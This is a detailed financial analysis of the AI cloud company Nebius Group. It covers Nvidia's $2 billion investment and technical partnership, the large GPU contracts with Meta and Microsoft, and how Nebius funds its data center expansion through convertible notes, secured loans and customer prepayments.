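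Until it exercises the warrant, Nvidia can vote only the shares it acquired in 2024, which carry about 0.2% of the votes. If it exercised the warrant in full, it would have 22.3 million votes out of about 576 million, or 3.9%. The holders of Class B shares would still have 58%.

Volozh's family trust held Class B shares with 45.3% of the votes in 2022. If it has kept them all, its voting share will have risen, because Nebius has far fewer Class A shares outstanding than before the Russian sale. Nvidia couldn't outvote the Class B holders acting together, even if every other Class A shareholder voted with it.

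Nvidia filed a Schedule 13G as a passive investor, certifying that it didn't hold its stake to change or influence control of Nebius. If its intentions changed, it would have to switch to the longer Schedule 13D and describe its plans, such as replacing directors or pushing for a merger. Nvidia could be penalized for lying in the certification, so the filing is reasonable evidence that it wasn't planning a takeover in July. Nvidia can still vote its shares and negotiate hard as a supplier.

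Nebius mentioned no board seat, board observer or veto for Nvidia in its March filing. The full agreement could contain rights that the filing's summary left out, but it would be surprising if Nebius had omitted a board seat, since it announced Accel's board rights in the much smaller 2024 placement.

Nvidia has more influence over Nebius as its main supplier than it would have with 3.9% of the votes. Nebius can't serve its largest customers without Nvidia's newest systems, and a late delivery could harm Nebius more than losing a shareholder vote.

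## The engineering partnership and the five-gigawatt target

When Nvidia invested, the two companies also announced a technical partnership covering data center design and support, software for running models, early deployment of new Nvidia chips, and monitoring of GPUs in operation. Its goal was to enable Nebius to deploy more than 5 gigawatts of Nvidia systems by the end of 2030.

By late 2025 Nebius was already designing its own racks and servers with Nvidia, according to *持仓整理* on the investment blog deepdivex.

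### Design help and inference software

Nvidia will give Nebius design materials for AI clusters (large groups of GPUs connected to work on one job) and carry out "technical reviews", SiliconANGLE reported. This help matters because Nebius has to start constructing each building long before its chips arrive. One of Nvidia's newest systems weighs about two tons and contains 72 GPUs and more than a thousand other chips. A hall designed for lighter, cooler servers may not have strong enough floors or enough cooling, and fixing that late could delay the project by months.

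Nvidia gets buildings that are ready when its chips ship, which matters because a customer with nowhere to install GPUs will probably delay its order. A data hall laid out around Nvidia's systems is also less convenient for a competitor's systems, though Nebius could adapt it.

The second part of the partnership covers inference, or running a trained model to answer users' requests. Nebius sells this through Token Factory, and its profit depends on how many answers it can get from each GPU. Token Factory supports speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts the next few words and the large model checks them. If most of the drafts are right, the large model produces the same answer in less time. Nvidia designs the chips, so its engineers can presumably help Nebius tune such methods.

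On the day of the announcement, Nebius added Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super to Token Factory. The model has 120 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) but uses only a tenth of them at a time, which makes it cheaper to run. Nvidia earns little from the model directly, but every customer who uses it on Nebius needs Nvidia GPUs. Software tuned for those GPUs also gives customers a reason not to move their inference to Google's or Amazon's chips.

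Token Factory's production workloads more than tripled in the second quarter of 2026, according to Nebius' *Letter to shareholders Q2 2026* (2026). This is weak evidence that the partnership works, because Nebius had launched the service only the previous autumn, so it was growing from a small base, and demand for inference was rising everywhere.

### New chips and fleet monitoring

The announcement named three products for early deployment:

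- Rubin is the GPU generation after Blackwell, and does the heavy calculation.
- Vera is a central processing unit (CPU), which runs ordinary programs and keeps the GPUs supplied with data.
- BlueField is a chip that takes over side jobs, such as managing storage, so that the CPU doesn't have to.

SiliconANGLE reported that Rubin is ten times more cost-efficient than Blackwell for inference, and that systems combining Rubin and Vera show the same improvement in work per watt. Gains that large usually apply to the workloads that suit a new chip best, so the average customer will probably see smaller ones. Even a threefold gain would be valuable to Nebius, though, because a site's power supply is hard to enlarge and more efficient chips let the company sell more computing from the same connection.

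The better Rubin is, the less customers will pay to use the Blackwell GPUs that Nebius already owns, unless computing power stays scarce. Ordering Rubin late wouldn't prevent this, because Nebius's competitors would install it anyway.

Nvidia gets a large early installation outside the hyperscalers. Faults in new systems tend to appear only when thousands run together, and an experienced operator can help Nvidia find them before most customers receive their systems.

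Monitoring could be a valuable part of the partnership. In a big cluster some GPU or cable is nearly always failing, and a single fault can stall a training job spread over thousands of chips. Software that detects a weak part early lets the operator replace it between jobs. In the 100-megawatt example from the start of the report, each 1% of rent lost to breakdowns would cost $15 million a year, or about 3.6% of the profit in the best case. Nvidia could also learn from the monitoring data how its products age under heavy use, which would help it design the next ones and set warranty terms.

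### Promises and hopes

Nvidia's payment is the firmest part of the arrangement because Nebius already has the money. Nvidia also promised technical help, but in loose terms, so an outsider couldn't easily tell whether it had supplied enough design advice or whether a deployment counted as early.

The 5 gigawatts are a goal that the deal "will help" Nebius reach, as Bloomberg Law put it, and the announcement promises little more. It states no commitment by Nebius to buy any number of GPUs or to use only Nvidia's chips. It also doesn't reserve any of Nvidia's output for Nebius, which has no published right to a share of the supply if Rubin systems run short. Nvidia had invested $2 billion in CoreWeave a few weeks earlier, and CoreWeave also plans more than 5 gigawatts by 2030, so it and Nebius could easily end up competing for the same chips.

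No such commitment has come to light since. In November, ServerNews described Nebius's financing as increasingly tied to particular customer contracts and mentioned no purchasing obligation to Nvidia. Nebius must still place ordinary orders for the GPUs it installs, and those orders are binding whether or not the partnership is. But under the public terms, Nebius could reach 2030 with 3 gigawatts without either company having broken a commitment.

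### How much of the 5 gigawatts exists

The five-gigawatt target is for deployed systems, so the closest measure of progress is active power. The last reported figure is 170 megawatts, from the end of 2025. Nebius has grown a lot since then. In the third quarter of 2026, four more sites started earning revenue, and the group's revenue reached $981 million that quarter. At $12 million a year per megawatt, Nebius's base figure for 2026, that revenue implies an average of very roughly 330 megawatts.

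| Type of power | Latest figure | Share of 5 gigawatts |
|---|---|---|
| Active, reported | 170 MW at the end of 2025 | 3% |
| Active, estimated from revenue | About 330 MW in the third quarter of 2026 | 7% |
| Connected | 800 MW to 1 GW, the target for the end of 2026 | 16–20% |
| Contracted | 4 GW, reported in November 2026 | 80% |

Nebius (2025) told investors that connected power means "fully built" data centers, but a finished building may not have its GPUs yet.

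The contracted figure has grown much faster than the others. In August 2025 Nebius was talking about 1 gigawatt of contracted power by the end of 2026. It raised that to 2.5 gigawatts in November, to more than 3 in February, to more than 4 in May and to 5 in August 2026. Meanwhile, its target for connected power stayed at 800 megawatts to 1 gigawatt, as Rivkin noted in *Nebius Group (NASDAQ:NBIS)*. Nebius has secured land and electricity fairly easily, but it hasn't promised to build any faster in 2026. Even the unchanged target is demanding, because Nebius had expected only 220 megawatts of connected power at the end of 2025, according to the investment blogger Cunha (2025), and had to roughly quadruple that in a year. Some leased capacity has since slipped into 2027.

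SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in August that Nebius plans to bring more than 1 gigawatt online each year from 2027. Four years at that pace, added to the 800 megawatts to 1 gigawatt planned for the end of 2026, would give it roughly 5 gigawatts by the end of 2030. The target Nebius set with Nvidia is therefore close to what its own building plan would produce. That plan leaves little margin, because adding only 750 megawatts a year would give Nebius about 4 gigawatts by the same date.

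SiliconANGLE's March article, unlike the announcement, described the 5 gigawatts as additional to what Nebius already had. The difference is small because Nebius had so little running at the time.

A bigger ambiguity is whether the target counts all the electricity a data center uses or only what reaches the computers. According to deepdivex, Nebius's sites draw about 1.13 watts for every watt that reaches the computers, because cooling and other equipment also use power. If the target counts everything, 5 gigawatts of supply is enough. If it counts only the computers, Nebius would need about 5.65 gigawatts of supply, and the 5 gigawatts it hopes to have under contract by the end of 2026 would support about 4.4 gigawatts of computers.

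### The sites

Most of the contracted power seems to be in the United States. The table lists the reported sizes of five sites. Several of these figures are maximums that Nebius will reach only if it builds every phase.

| Site | Reported size | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Independence, Missouri | Up to 1,200 MW | Approved by early 2026 |
| Pennsylvania | Up to 1,200 MW | Power and land secured by May 2026 |
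| New Jersey | 300 MW | Under construction in March 2026, later phases due in 2027 |
| France | 240 MW | Planned in February 2026 |
| Finland, original data center | 75 MW | Expansion to this size planned in 2024 |

These add up to about 3 gigawatts. Much of the remaining gigawatt under contract presumably comes from sites such as Nebius's leased space in Kansas City and its data centers in Britain and Iceland.

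The Missouri and Pennsylvania campuses account for up to 2.4 gigawatts, or 60% of the power Nebius had contracted by November. Nebius will own the Pennsylvania site, so it will pay more of the construction cost there than it would in a leased building. Each campus would be four times the size of the New Jersey site, which was Nebius's largest in March 2026. A dispute over a grid connection or a planning permit at either campus could prevent Nebius from meeting its 2030 target, even with Nvidia's help.

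Nebius would also need tenants for all this capacity. Its large second-quarter contracts were worth $20–25 million a year per megawatt, according to Rivkin. At those prices, 5 fully rented gigawatts would bring in $100–125 billion a year. That is about twice the neocloud market that Gartner's figures imply for 2030, and at least a quarter of the one Synergy expects by 2031. Rents could fall well below 2026 levels as more data centers open, but even at $12 million per megawatt Nebius would collect $60 billion a year. Its goal therefore fits only the more optimistic view of demand. In a Reuters story carried by Euronext, the Emarketer analyst Jacob Bourne said demand was soaring but questioned how durable and diversified it would be outside the AI industry.

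### What 5 gigawatts would cost

Nebius's payback figures give a rough cost per gigawatt. In the second quarter, the company expected revenue to cover its capital expenditure in 22 months. At annual revenue of $20–25 million per megawatt, that implies spending of $37–46 million per megawatt. The third-quarter figures point to about $40 million. One gigawatt would then cost about $40 billion, and 5 gigawatts about $200 billion (range $185–230 billion). The company's plan to spend $40–45 billion in 2027 while adding more than 1 gigawatt fits this estimate.

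Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave a higher figure in August 2025, telling investors that a 1-gigawatt AI data center costs $50–60 billion. At that price, 5 gigawatts would cost $250–300 billion. The gap may be partly because Nebius leases some of its buildings, which landlords pay to construct. Huang was also speaking before Rubin went on sale, and the cost per gigawatt may have changed since.

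Huang put Nvidia's share at about $35 billion per gigawatt, or 58–70% of the total cost. Volozh's breakdown gives a similar amount for GPUs and the servers around them: $32 billion, or 80% of Nebius's $40 billion cost per gigawatt. Some of that goes to other suppliers, though, for items such as memory, power supplies and assembly. Applying Huang's low-end share of 58% to Nebius's cost gives Nvidia about $23 billion per gigawatt.

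| Basis | Cost of 5 gigawatts | Nvidia equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Nebius's payback figures, with Huang's percentages | About $200bn | $117–140bn |
| Huang's figures | $250–300bn | About $175bn |

Nvidia's $2 billion is 1% or less of the cost on either basis. At $40 million per megawatt, it would pay for 50 megawatts, about a sixth of the New Jersey site. If Nebius reached the five-gigawatt target, Nvidia would sell it roughly $60–90 of equipment by the end of 2030 for each dollar Nvidia invested.

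Nebius was already expanding fast before the deal, so it would have bought many of these GPUs without Nvidia's investment. But Nvidia needs only a small increase in sales to justify the expense, especially since it also holds shares that it can sell. If its money and advice led Nebius to deploy just 100 megawatts more than it otherwise would have, Nvidia would sell an extra $2.3–3.5 billion of equipment.

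## The contracts with Meta and Microsoft

Most of the revenue that Nebius has under contract comes from Meta and Microsoft.

Nebius signed its largest contract with Meta on 13 March 2026 and announced it on 16 March. The contract consists of several five-year orders worth "up to approximately $27 billion" in total, according to Nebius' *Commercial Agreement with Meta* (2026). Meta has committed to $12 billion of that and will pay the other $15 billion only to the extent that Nebius doesn't sell certain capacity to other customers.

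### The firm $12 billion

Meta's firm orders are for dedicated clusters that will use Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems and include storage and network connections. Nebius will deliver them in stages from early 2027, at several sites that it didn't name.

The firm orders average $2.4 billion a year. Nebius didn't disclose how much power they need, but its contracts have tended to bring in $12–25 million a year per megawatt. At that rate, the orders would fill roughly 100–200 megawatts, which would cost $4–8 billion to build at $40 million per megawatt.

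Nebius left its 2026 forecasts unchanged when it announced the contract because the revenue doesn't start until 2027. The spending starts sooner, and in May the company raised its planned capital expenditure for 2026 to $20–25 billion, partly to prepare for 2027 demand that customers had already begun to commit to (MarketBeat, 2026).

### When Meta must pay the other $15 billion

The remaining order is a backstop. Nebius intends to rent certain upcoming clusters to its ordinary cloud customers, and Meta must buy any capacity Nebius hasn't sold. Meta must keep paying for that capacity until five years after Nebius first deployed it.

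If Nebius opened one of these clusters on 1 July 2027 with 80% of it sold, Meta would have to pay for the other 20% until the end of June 2032. If another customer left after two years and Nebius couldn't replace it, Meta would apparently have to take over that capacity for the last three years. Nebius didn't describe this case in its summary, but it wrote that Meta must buy unsold capacity "for the remainder of the period", which would be odd wording if the obligation could begin only on the first day. On this reading, the backstop also protects Nebius when a customer's contract ends well before the GPUs wear out.

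The $15 billion is in effect a minimum for what these clusters will earn. Nebius can't rent the same GPU to two customers, so any capacity it sells elsewhere reduces what Meta owes. If it sells all of the capacity to others, Meta pays nothing under this order, and Nebius probably earns more than Meta would have paid. Meta would pay the full $27 billion only if Nebius sold none of the capacity to anyone else.

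Nebius may be free to leave the whole amount to Meta, because it described selling to others as its "current intention". It didn't publish the price Meta would pay, how much notice Meta would get, or how hard Nebius must look for other customers. The price matters most, because a backstop at half the market rent would protect Nebius much less than one at the full rent.

On its own, the backstop looks unattractive for Meta. Meta would have to buy the most capacity when other demand was weakest, which is also when it could rent GPUs cheaply elsewhere. But Nebius wrote that Meta made the commitment "in connection with access to" the Vera Rubin clusters, so Meta seems to have got early access to new chips partly by agreeing to buy capacity that Nebius couldn't sell to others.

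### Microsoft's contract of September 2025

Nebius signed its first contract with a hyperscaler on 8 September 2025. Microsoft agreed to rent dedicated GPU capacity at a new data center in Vineland, New Jersey, for about $17.4 billion through 2031, according to Nebius' *Commercial Agreement with Microsoft* (2025). Microsoft can also buy extra services or capacity, which would raise the total to about $19.4 billion.

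The contract took effect only once Nebius confirmed that it had found any additional financing it needed for the construction. Nebius planned to fund the work with cash from the contract and loans secured on it.

*Microsoft Committed $7 Billion Upfront in Nebius AI Deal* (The Energy Mag, 2026) describes further details from Nebius's annual report of April 2026. Microsoft must pay up to $17.39 billion whether or not it uses the GPUs. About $6.96 billion of that, or 40%, is due upfront, and Nebius will invoice the rest monthly until October 2031. Nebius delivered the first of nine tranches in November 2025 and the second in February 2026, and most of the others were due in the second half of 2026. If each tranche runs for five years, the October 2031 end date implies that the last was due around October 2026.

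Calling Microsoft's $6.96 billion "upfront" is slightly misleading, because the payments depend on Nebius deploying the GPUs and making them available, and Microsoft didn't pay the full amount at signing. At the end of 2025, Nebius held $1.58 billion of deferred revenue, which is money customers had paid for computing they hadn't yet received. Even if all of it came from Microsoft, Microsoft still had about $5.4 billion of the upfront total left to pay.

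Nebius expected more than $9 billion in customer prepayments in 2026, enough to cover about half of its capital expenditure, according to Constellation Research's *Nebius’ Q2 revenue boom*. Microsoft's $5.4 billion would make up around 60% of those prepayments if Nebius delivered every tranche on time. Deferred revenue had reached almost $6 billion by the end of June, according to The Next Web's *Nebius revenue grew 454%*.

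Nebius's revenue from Microsoft will average about $3.5 billion a year, but the monthly invoices will bring in only about $2.1 billion of that because of the prepayments.

Microsoft also seems to have got a good price. If it is renting all 300 megawatts of the New Jersey site, it pays about $11.6 million a year per megawatt, roughly half the rate in the large contracts of mid-2026. Nebius gave up the later rise in rents in exchange for five years of secure income, a reasonable choice for a company that was still small.

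### Meta's first contract and the deals since March

Meta signed its first large contract with Nebius in November 2025, worth about $3 billion over five years, which Nebius (2025) announced with its quarterly results. TechInformed reported that Nebius told shareholders it would have sold Meta more if it had had the capacity, and that it planned to deploy the GPUs within three months. Nebius met that schedule, and Meta had all of its capacity by early February 2026, according to BitcoinMiningStock's *Nebius Group N.V. Q4 FY2025 Earnings Call*. The contract should bring in about $150 million a quarter, equal to about 25% of Nebius's revenue in the second quarter of 2026.

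Nebius has signed smaller contracts since the March deal. SiliconANGLE reported that in the second quarter of 2026 it signed four contracts with an average value of more than $1 billion. The customers were the model developers Cohere and Reflection AI, an investment firm, and another neocloud that Nebius didn't name. About 70% of the deals Nebius signed that quarter included prepayments.

The four contracts broaden Nebius's customer base only somewhat. Cohere and Reflection AI are much younger and smaller than Meta, so their ability to pay for several years depends more on raising money from investors. The neocloud may be renting capacity to serve its own customers, whose identities aren't public.

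### How much depends on two customers

The table sets out the three contracts with Meta and Microsoft. The yearly averages divide each firm value by five.

| Contract | Deliveries | Firm value | Average per year | Possible extra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, September 2025 | November 2025 onward | $17.4bn | $3.5bn | $2bn, if Microsoft wants it |
| Meta, November 2025 | Complete by February 2026 | $3bn | $0.6bn | None announced |
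| Meta, March 2026 | From early 2027 | $12bn | $2.4bn | Up to $15bn, if Nebius doesn't sell it elsewhere |
| Total | | $32.4bn | $6.5bn | Up to $17bn |

Once fully delivered, the firm commitments will bring Nebius about $6.5 billion a year, roughly two thirds more than the company's annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Meta's backstop could add or protect another $3 billion a year. The Microsoft contract and Meta's first contract together average $4.1 billion a year, about half of the $7–9 billion in run-rate revenue Nebius was targeting for the end of 2026.

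Published totals for Nebius's backlog (revenue customers have committed to but Nebius hasn't yet earned) vary because they count the backstop and Microsoft's option differently. SiliconANGLE's figure of up to $46.4 billion for Meta and Microsoft is the sum of the maximum values of the Microsoft contract and Meta's second contract. It excludes Meta's first. In June, Visible Alpha (2026), a financial data company owned by S&P Global, put all of Nebius's long-term agreements at more than $45 billion. Nebius gave a lower figure in August, more than $40 billion in customer commitments, according to the Reuters story carried by Euronext, although it had just announced the four new contracts.

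The most likely explanation is that Visible Alpha included Meta's backstop and Nebius didn't. The firm commitments from Meta and Microsoft plus the four new contracts come to at least $36.4 billion, and smaller customers could easily make up the rest of Nebius's $40 billion. Leaving out the backstop also makes more sense, because if Nebius rents a backstopped cluster to Cohere, counting both Cohere's payments and Meta's promise would count the same GPUs twice.

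On this reading, Microsoft accounts for 43% of the commitments and Meta for 38%, or about four fifths together. Their combined share is probably a little lower, because Nebius has already earned part of the older contracts' value and puts its total commitments at "more than" $40 billion.

Neither customer is likely to go bankrupt, which makes this concentration less dangerous than depending on two startups and lets Nebius borrow against the contracts at lower interest rates. The bigger danger is that they won't renew the three contracts, which mostly run out between late 2030 and 2032. Nebius would then have to find new tenants for about $6.5 billion a year of aging capacity. Meta and Microsoft also have a lot of bargaining power before then, because losing either would seriously hurt Nebius.

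### What happens if Nebius delivers late

Microsoft can cancel a tranche if Nebius still hasn't delivered it by the end of a grace period and can't offer other capacity. Nebius must also pay damages for late delivery. An average tranche is worth about $1.9 billion over its life, or $390 million a year. Microsoft can end the entire contract only for more serious reasons, such as a material breach that Nebius doesn't fix within 60 days.

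Late delivery also delays Microsoft's upfront payments, which can hurt Nebius long before Microsoft cancels anything. In August Nebius said Vineland was on schedule. But by November the research firm Aterio estimated that about 140 megawatts there could slip into 2027 because of permit problems for on-site power, according to ServerNews' *У неооблачных партнёров Microsoft возникли задержки со строительством ИИ ЦОД* (2026). If Microsoft's payments are spread evenly over 300 megawatts, about $3.2 billion of the upfront money is for the affected capacity. Each month of delay would also postpone about $135 million of revenue.

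Nebius has more work to do after finishing the building before it can get paid. Its infrastructure chief, Andrey Korolenko, told investors that the company must then commission the site, build the network and clusters, install its software platform and bring the customer on board.

Microsoft has responded differently to delays at other neoclouds. In August 2026 it accepted a Texas data center from IREN, a former cryptocurrency miner, after equipment shortages had delayed the project. But in October it withdrew as the main customer of a data center that Nscale was building in Essex, England, where there were grid delays, according to a Telegraph report cited in Dina's *Microsoft reportedly quits Nscale’s UK data centre before IPO* (2026). In November Microsoft was reviewing projects linked to IREN, Nebius and Nscale and dropping some that it considered risky, according to EconoTimes' *IREN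 and Microsoft Revise Texas Data Center Schedule; Delays Possible* (2026). EconoTimes didn't identify the dropped projects.

Losing a tranche might not cost Nebius much rent while GPUs are scarce, because new customers were paying about twice Microsoft's estimated price per megawatt in mid-2026. Nebius would still lose the prepayment and a very creditworthy tenant, and would have to find a replacement quickly. The shortage also gives Microsoft a reason to be patient.

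Meta's March contract has milder published terms for late delivery. Meta would pay discounted monthly fees, though Nebius didn't say how large the discount is or how long a delay Meta must tolerate. The contract also contains termination rights, which Nebius called customary but didn't describe.

### The five days between Nvidia and Meta

Nebius signed with Nvidia on Wednesday 11 March and with Meta on Friday 13 March, though it didn't announce the Meta contract until Monday 16 March. Contracts of this size usually take weeks or months to negotiate, so Nebius was almost certainly talking to both companies at once.

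Nothing public shows that Nvidia's investment or the Meta contract depended on the other. Nebius didn't mention the investment in its filing or press release about Meta, and The Next Web's *Meta commits up to $27 billion to Nebius* (2026) described it as part of "a separate partnership". Nebius also listed no financing condition for the Meta contract like the one in its Microsoft contract. But it published only summaries of the Nvidia and Meta agreements, so the full texts could connect the two deals.

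The deals are connected in practice by the supply of chips. Nebius could hardly have promised Meta one of the first large Vera Rubin installations without expecting Nvidia to deliver the systems. So when Nvidia agreed to pay $94.94 a share, it may have known about a big upcoming order from Meta that ordinary investors didn't know about. Nebius knew about the order too, so Nvidia wouldn't have misled the seller, but Nebius's existing shareholders might have got a better price if the company had announced the Meta contract first.

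Each deal also made the other less risky. Nvidia's $2 billion would pay for between a quarter and a half of the capacity that Meta's firm orders probably require, and Meta's commitment made it more likely that Nebius could rent out the chips it bought. In November 2025, four months before Nvidia's investment, Meta already wanted more capacity than Nebius could supply. Meta would probably have signed another contract without Nvidia's investment, although Nebius might have taken longer to fund the construction. This matters for judging whether Nvidia's money created new demand for its chips or helped Nebius meet existing demand.

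## How Nebius raises the rest of the money

In November 2026, Nebius expected capital expenditure of about $27 billion for the year and $40–45 billion in 2027, according to ServerNews. Nvidia's $2 billion is about 7% of the 2026 figure and would have covered 25 days of spending at Nebius's third-quarter rate.

In March, a Nebius executive called the company "well-funded" for the $16–20 billion it then planned to spend in 2026, according to Reuters' *Nebius says "well-funded" for AI race after closing $4.3 billion debt raise* (2026). Over the next eight months, Nebius increased its planned spending by $7–11 billion, so it had to keep raising money.

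The table shows Nebius's main sources of money in the first nine months of 2026. The figure for customers is the increase in deferred revenue, taken from 金融界's *股价跳水！Nebius(NBIS.US)全年营收指引不及预期、明年资本开支指引超400亿美元，难缓AI支出融资担忧* (2026).

| Source, January–September 2026 | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Convertible notes | $10.1bn | 49% |
| Customers' advance payments | $7.8bn | 38% |
| Nvidia's warrant | $2.0bn | 10% |
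| Loan secured on GPUs | $0.8bn | 4% |

These total $20.7 billion. Nebius spent $15.4 billion on capital expenditure over the same months, and its cash rose from $3.7 billion to $7.4 billion.

### Convertible notes

Nebius priced its first 2026 notes on 17 March, six days after Nvidia's investment. It sold $2.59 billion of five-year notes paying 1.25% a year and $1.75 billion of seven-year notes paying 2.625%, according to Morgan Lewis (2026).

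Nebius (2026) set the conversion price, the price per share at which holders can exchange their notes for shares, at $183.22 for the five-year notes and $180.31 for the seven-year notes. The lower price was 55% above that day's share price of $116.33.

An investor can exchange $1,000 of the seven-year notes for 5.546 Class A shares, which would be worth $1,664 at a share price of $300. If the share price is $100 in March 2033, the shares will be worth only $555, so the investor will take cash instead. Nebius must then repay $1,200, because the amount due grows to 120% of the original loan.

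That extra 20% makes the notes cost Nebius more than their stated interest rates. If nobody converts, Nebius will pay about 5% a year in total on the March notes. In the third quarter, Nebius recorded interest costs of $112.5 million, although the regular payments on its notes were only about $50 million. Most of the difference probably comes from the growing repayment amounts.

In August Nebius sold another $5.75 billion of convertible notes, one of the largest such offerings on record according to a Reuters report cited by Morgan Lewis (2026). Nebius's share price had risen to $223.90, and the notes convert at $313.46 a share if due in 2030 and $324.65 if due in 2034 (StorageNewsletter, *Nebius Group Announces Pricing of Upsized Private Offering of $5.0 Billion*, 2026).

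At the same time, holders of $800 million of older notes exchanged them for about 15.8 million shares, worth about $3.5 billion. Nebius had issued the notes in June 2025 with a conversion price of $51.45. It still gave up fewer shares than if it had sold stock that month, when raising $800 million at the market price of about $36.75 would have required nearly 22 million shares.

The holders were already entitled to about 15.5 million shares, and Nebius gave them roughly 250,000 more to convert their debt early. It recorded a $49.5 million cost for this. In return, it no longer has to repay $980 million that was due in 2029 and 2031.

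### The loan secured on GPUs

In July 2026 Nebius borrowed about $775 million in its first loan secured by GPUs and the customer payments they earn. According to Nebius (2026), the interest rate is 2.5 percentage points above SOFR, a benchmark for overnight lending in dollars, and the loan runs until 31 October 2030. A group of banks led by Japan's MUFG provided the money and offered significantly more than Nebius wanted.

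The borrowers are two Nebius subsidiaries, one in Delaware and one in Finland. They have pledged nearly everything they own, including the GPUs and the customer contract, and Nebius has pledged its shares in them. The customer's payments cover the loan, and the subsidiaries must keep their available cash flow to at least 1.15 times the interest and repayments due.

Nebius has described the customer only as investment-grade, meaning credit-rating agencies consider it unlikely to default. The loan is for GPUs already in service, so Meta's first contract fits best. Nebius had finished delivering that contract by February but was still delivering Microsoft's capacity in July.

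The parent company hasn't guaranteed the whole debt. The Energy Mag reported that the parent's guarantees generally cover only specified "bad acts" by the borrowers and certain services from other Nebius subsidiaries, such as managing the equipment and housing it in their data centers. Those services matter to the banks because the GPUs can't earn revenue without power and a network connection.

Nebius had already bought and installed the GPUs, so the loan replaced money it had spent. It can use that money to build capacity for other customers, including startups whose contracts banks wouldn't lend against on such good terms.

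### What the banks could recover

A fall in the value of the chips doesn't hurt the banks while the customer keeps paying. If the customer stops paying while GPUs are still scarce, the banks can rent the chips to someone else or sell them. The main danger is that the chips lose value and the customer stops paying at the same time, which is plausible because a customer has the most reason to fight its contract when computing is cheap elsewhere.

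Nebius hasn't published the loan's repayment schedule, but if the subsidiaries repay the $775 million in equal installments, they would repay about $181 million a year. At an interest rate of 6%, they would also pay about $41 million in interest in the first year. They would therefore need around $255 million of available cash flow that year to meet the 1.15 requirement.

The next table shows what the banks would recover by selling the GPUs if the customer stopped paying, assuming the chips lose value evenly over three or five years. It leaves out selling costs, cash reserves and any compensation from the customer.

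| Customer stops paying after | Loan outstanding | Recovered if GPUs last five years | Recovered if GPUs last three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | $594m | All | All |
| Two years | $414m | All | $333m |
| Three years | $233m | All | Nothing |

The banks are fairly safe on these assumptions because the loan shrinks nearly as fast as the chips lose value. They would lose money only if the GPUs became obsolete quickly and a creditworthy customer also got out of its contract. But a forced sale of thousands of GPUs could bring in less than the values in the table, especially if other neoclouds were selling too.

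Nebius would bear the first loss in any of these cases. It would lose the subsidiaries' remaining value and the income it expected from them, but the banks generally couldn't pursue the rest of the group for what they were still owed.

### The Citi loan

In October, Nebius agreed to a different kind of debt, a $3.5 billion loan with Citi for data centers and GPUs. It must repay the loan within 364 days. *Bridge Facility, Explained* (Sean, 2026) describes it as a bridge loan, a short loan that the borrower expects to replace with a longer one.

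The interest rate starts at 2.75 percentage points above SOFR and rises by a quarter point every 90 days, up to 3.5 points. The rising rate gives Nebius a reason to find other money soon, and it can repay early without a penalty. If it borrowed the full amount for the whole term, the interest above SOFR would cost about $110 million. Sean found no figure in Nebius's filings for how much it has drawn.

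In February, Nave had presented the absence of corporate debt as a choice. Eight months later, the company had pledged to Citi substantially all the assets of the parent and two main subsidiaries, with some exceptions. That put Citi ahead of the holders of the company's convertible notes, who have no security.

Nebius probably needed at least part of this money to finish the year. After September, it still had to pay for about $11.6 billion of its planned 2026 capital expenditure. It had $7.4 billion in cash, and its forecast for customers' advance payments implied perhaps another $2 billion by December. That left a gap of roughly $2 billion, which Nebius could reduce with other earnings and by delaying payment of some bills.

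Nebius announced the loan at a poor time. Reuters' *Nebius gets $3.5 billion Citi facility for data center growth* (2026) reported that CoreWeave's bonds had just fallen sharply, setting off a sell-off in AI infrastructure shares. Nebius's shares fell 7.3% to $158.89 that day, according to Dow Jones' *Nebius Shares Down on $3.5 Billion Loan for Data Centers, GPUs* (2026). Moadel (2026), in *Nebius Declines 6% Despite Fresh Citi Financing*, saw the fall as a sign of doubt about debt-funded growth, though large technology shares also fell that day.

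### Customers' advance payments

Advance payments from customers have become Nebius's cheapest large source of money. The company expects about $10 billion of them in 2026 and $17–20 billion in 2027. Contracts with advance payments made up more than 90% of the contract value it signed in the third quarter, according to 东方财富网's *Nebius第三季度客户预付款覆盖相关资本开支逾100% 2027年资本开支计划达400亿至450亿美元* (2026).

Nebius pays no stated interest on an advance payment and issues no new shares for it. It may still pay indirectly, since a customer that pays years ahead can ask for a lower price. In the third quarter, however, Nebius got higher prices as well as larger advance payments, apparently because customers wanted GPUs badly enough to agree to both.

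Customers' payments toward construction are an unreliable source of money. If GPUs become easier to rent, customers will have little reason to help a neocloud build, and Nebius will have to borrow more just when lenders are worrying about falling GPU rental prices.

### Shares, other holdings and partners' data centers

Nebius has relied much less on selling ordinary shares. Moadel mentions sales of treasury shares but gives no amount. The money listed in the first table already exceeds what Nebius spent and what it added to its cash combined, so any other share sales before October were probably small.

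Nebius could also sell its stakes in other businesses. It recorded gains of $781 million on such stakes in the first nine months of 2026, but these came from higher estimated values and brought in no cash. It still listed ClickHouse and Toloka among its holdings in July and hasn't announced a sale of either. The ClickHouse stake, estimated at $3.75 billion in February, would pay for about a month of the spending planned for 2027.

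In July, Nebius was also introducing partnerships that would let it expand with less of its own money. The Energy Mag reported that partners provide buildings and power, while Nebius supplies the software, system design and customers. Nave called these partnerships "asset-light".

How much Nebius saves depends on who buys the GPUs, which neither Nave's statement nor The Energy Mag's description makes clear. If a partner supplied only the land, power and building, Nebius would save around $800 million of the roughly $4 billion it would normally spend on 100 megawatts. If the partner also bought the GPUs and servers, Nebius would save nearly all of it, but the partner would presumably want most of the rent.

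### Whether Nvidia made the other money cheaper

Nvidia's investment could have made lending to Nebius safer. Nebius never has to repay the $2 billion, and if the company failed, its lenders would be paid before Nvidia got anything. Nvidia's support might also have persuaded investors that Nebius would get the chips it needed.

Nebius priced its September 2025 notes two days after signing its contract with Microsoft (Nebius, 2025), and it priced the March notes one day after announcing its contract with Meta. Both sales followed good news about a huge customer, but only the March sale also followed a large investment by Nvidia.

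In the table, the first figure in each pair is for the shorter notes and the second for the longer ones. The last row combines the interest with the extra amount due at maturity.

| | September 2025 | March 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount sold | $3.16bn | $4.34bn | $5.75bn |
| Length in years | 5 / 7 | 5 / 7 | 3.5 / 7.5 |
| Interest rate | 1% / 2.75% | 1.25% / 2.625% | 0.5% / 4.5% |
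| Repayment, as a share of the loan | 115% / 115% | 120% / 120% | 110% / 125% |
| Conversion price above share price | 50% / 50% | 57.5% / 55% | 40% / 45% |
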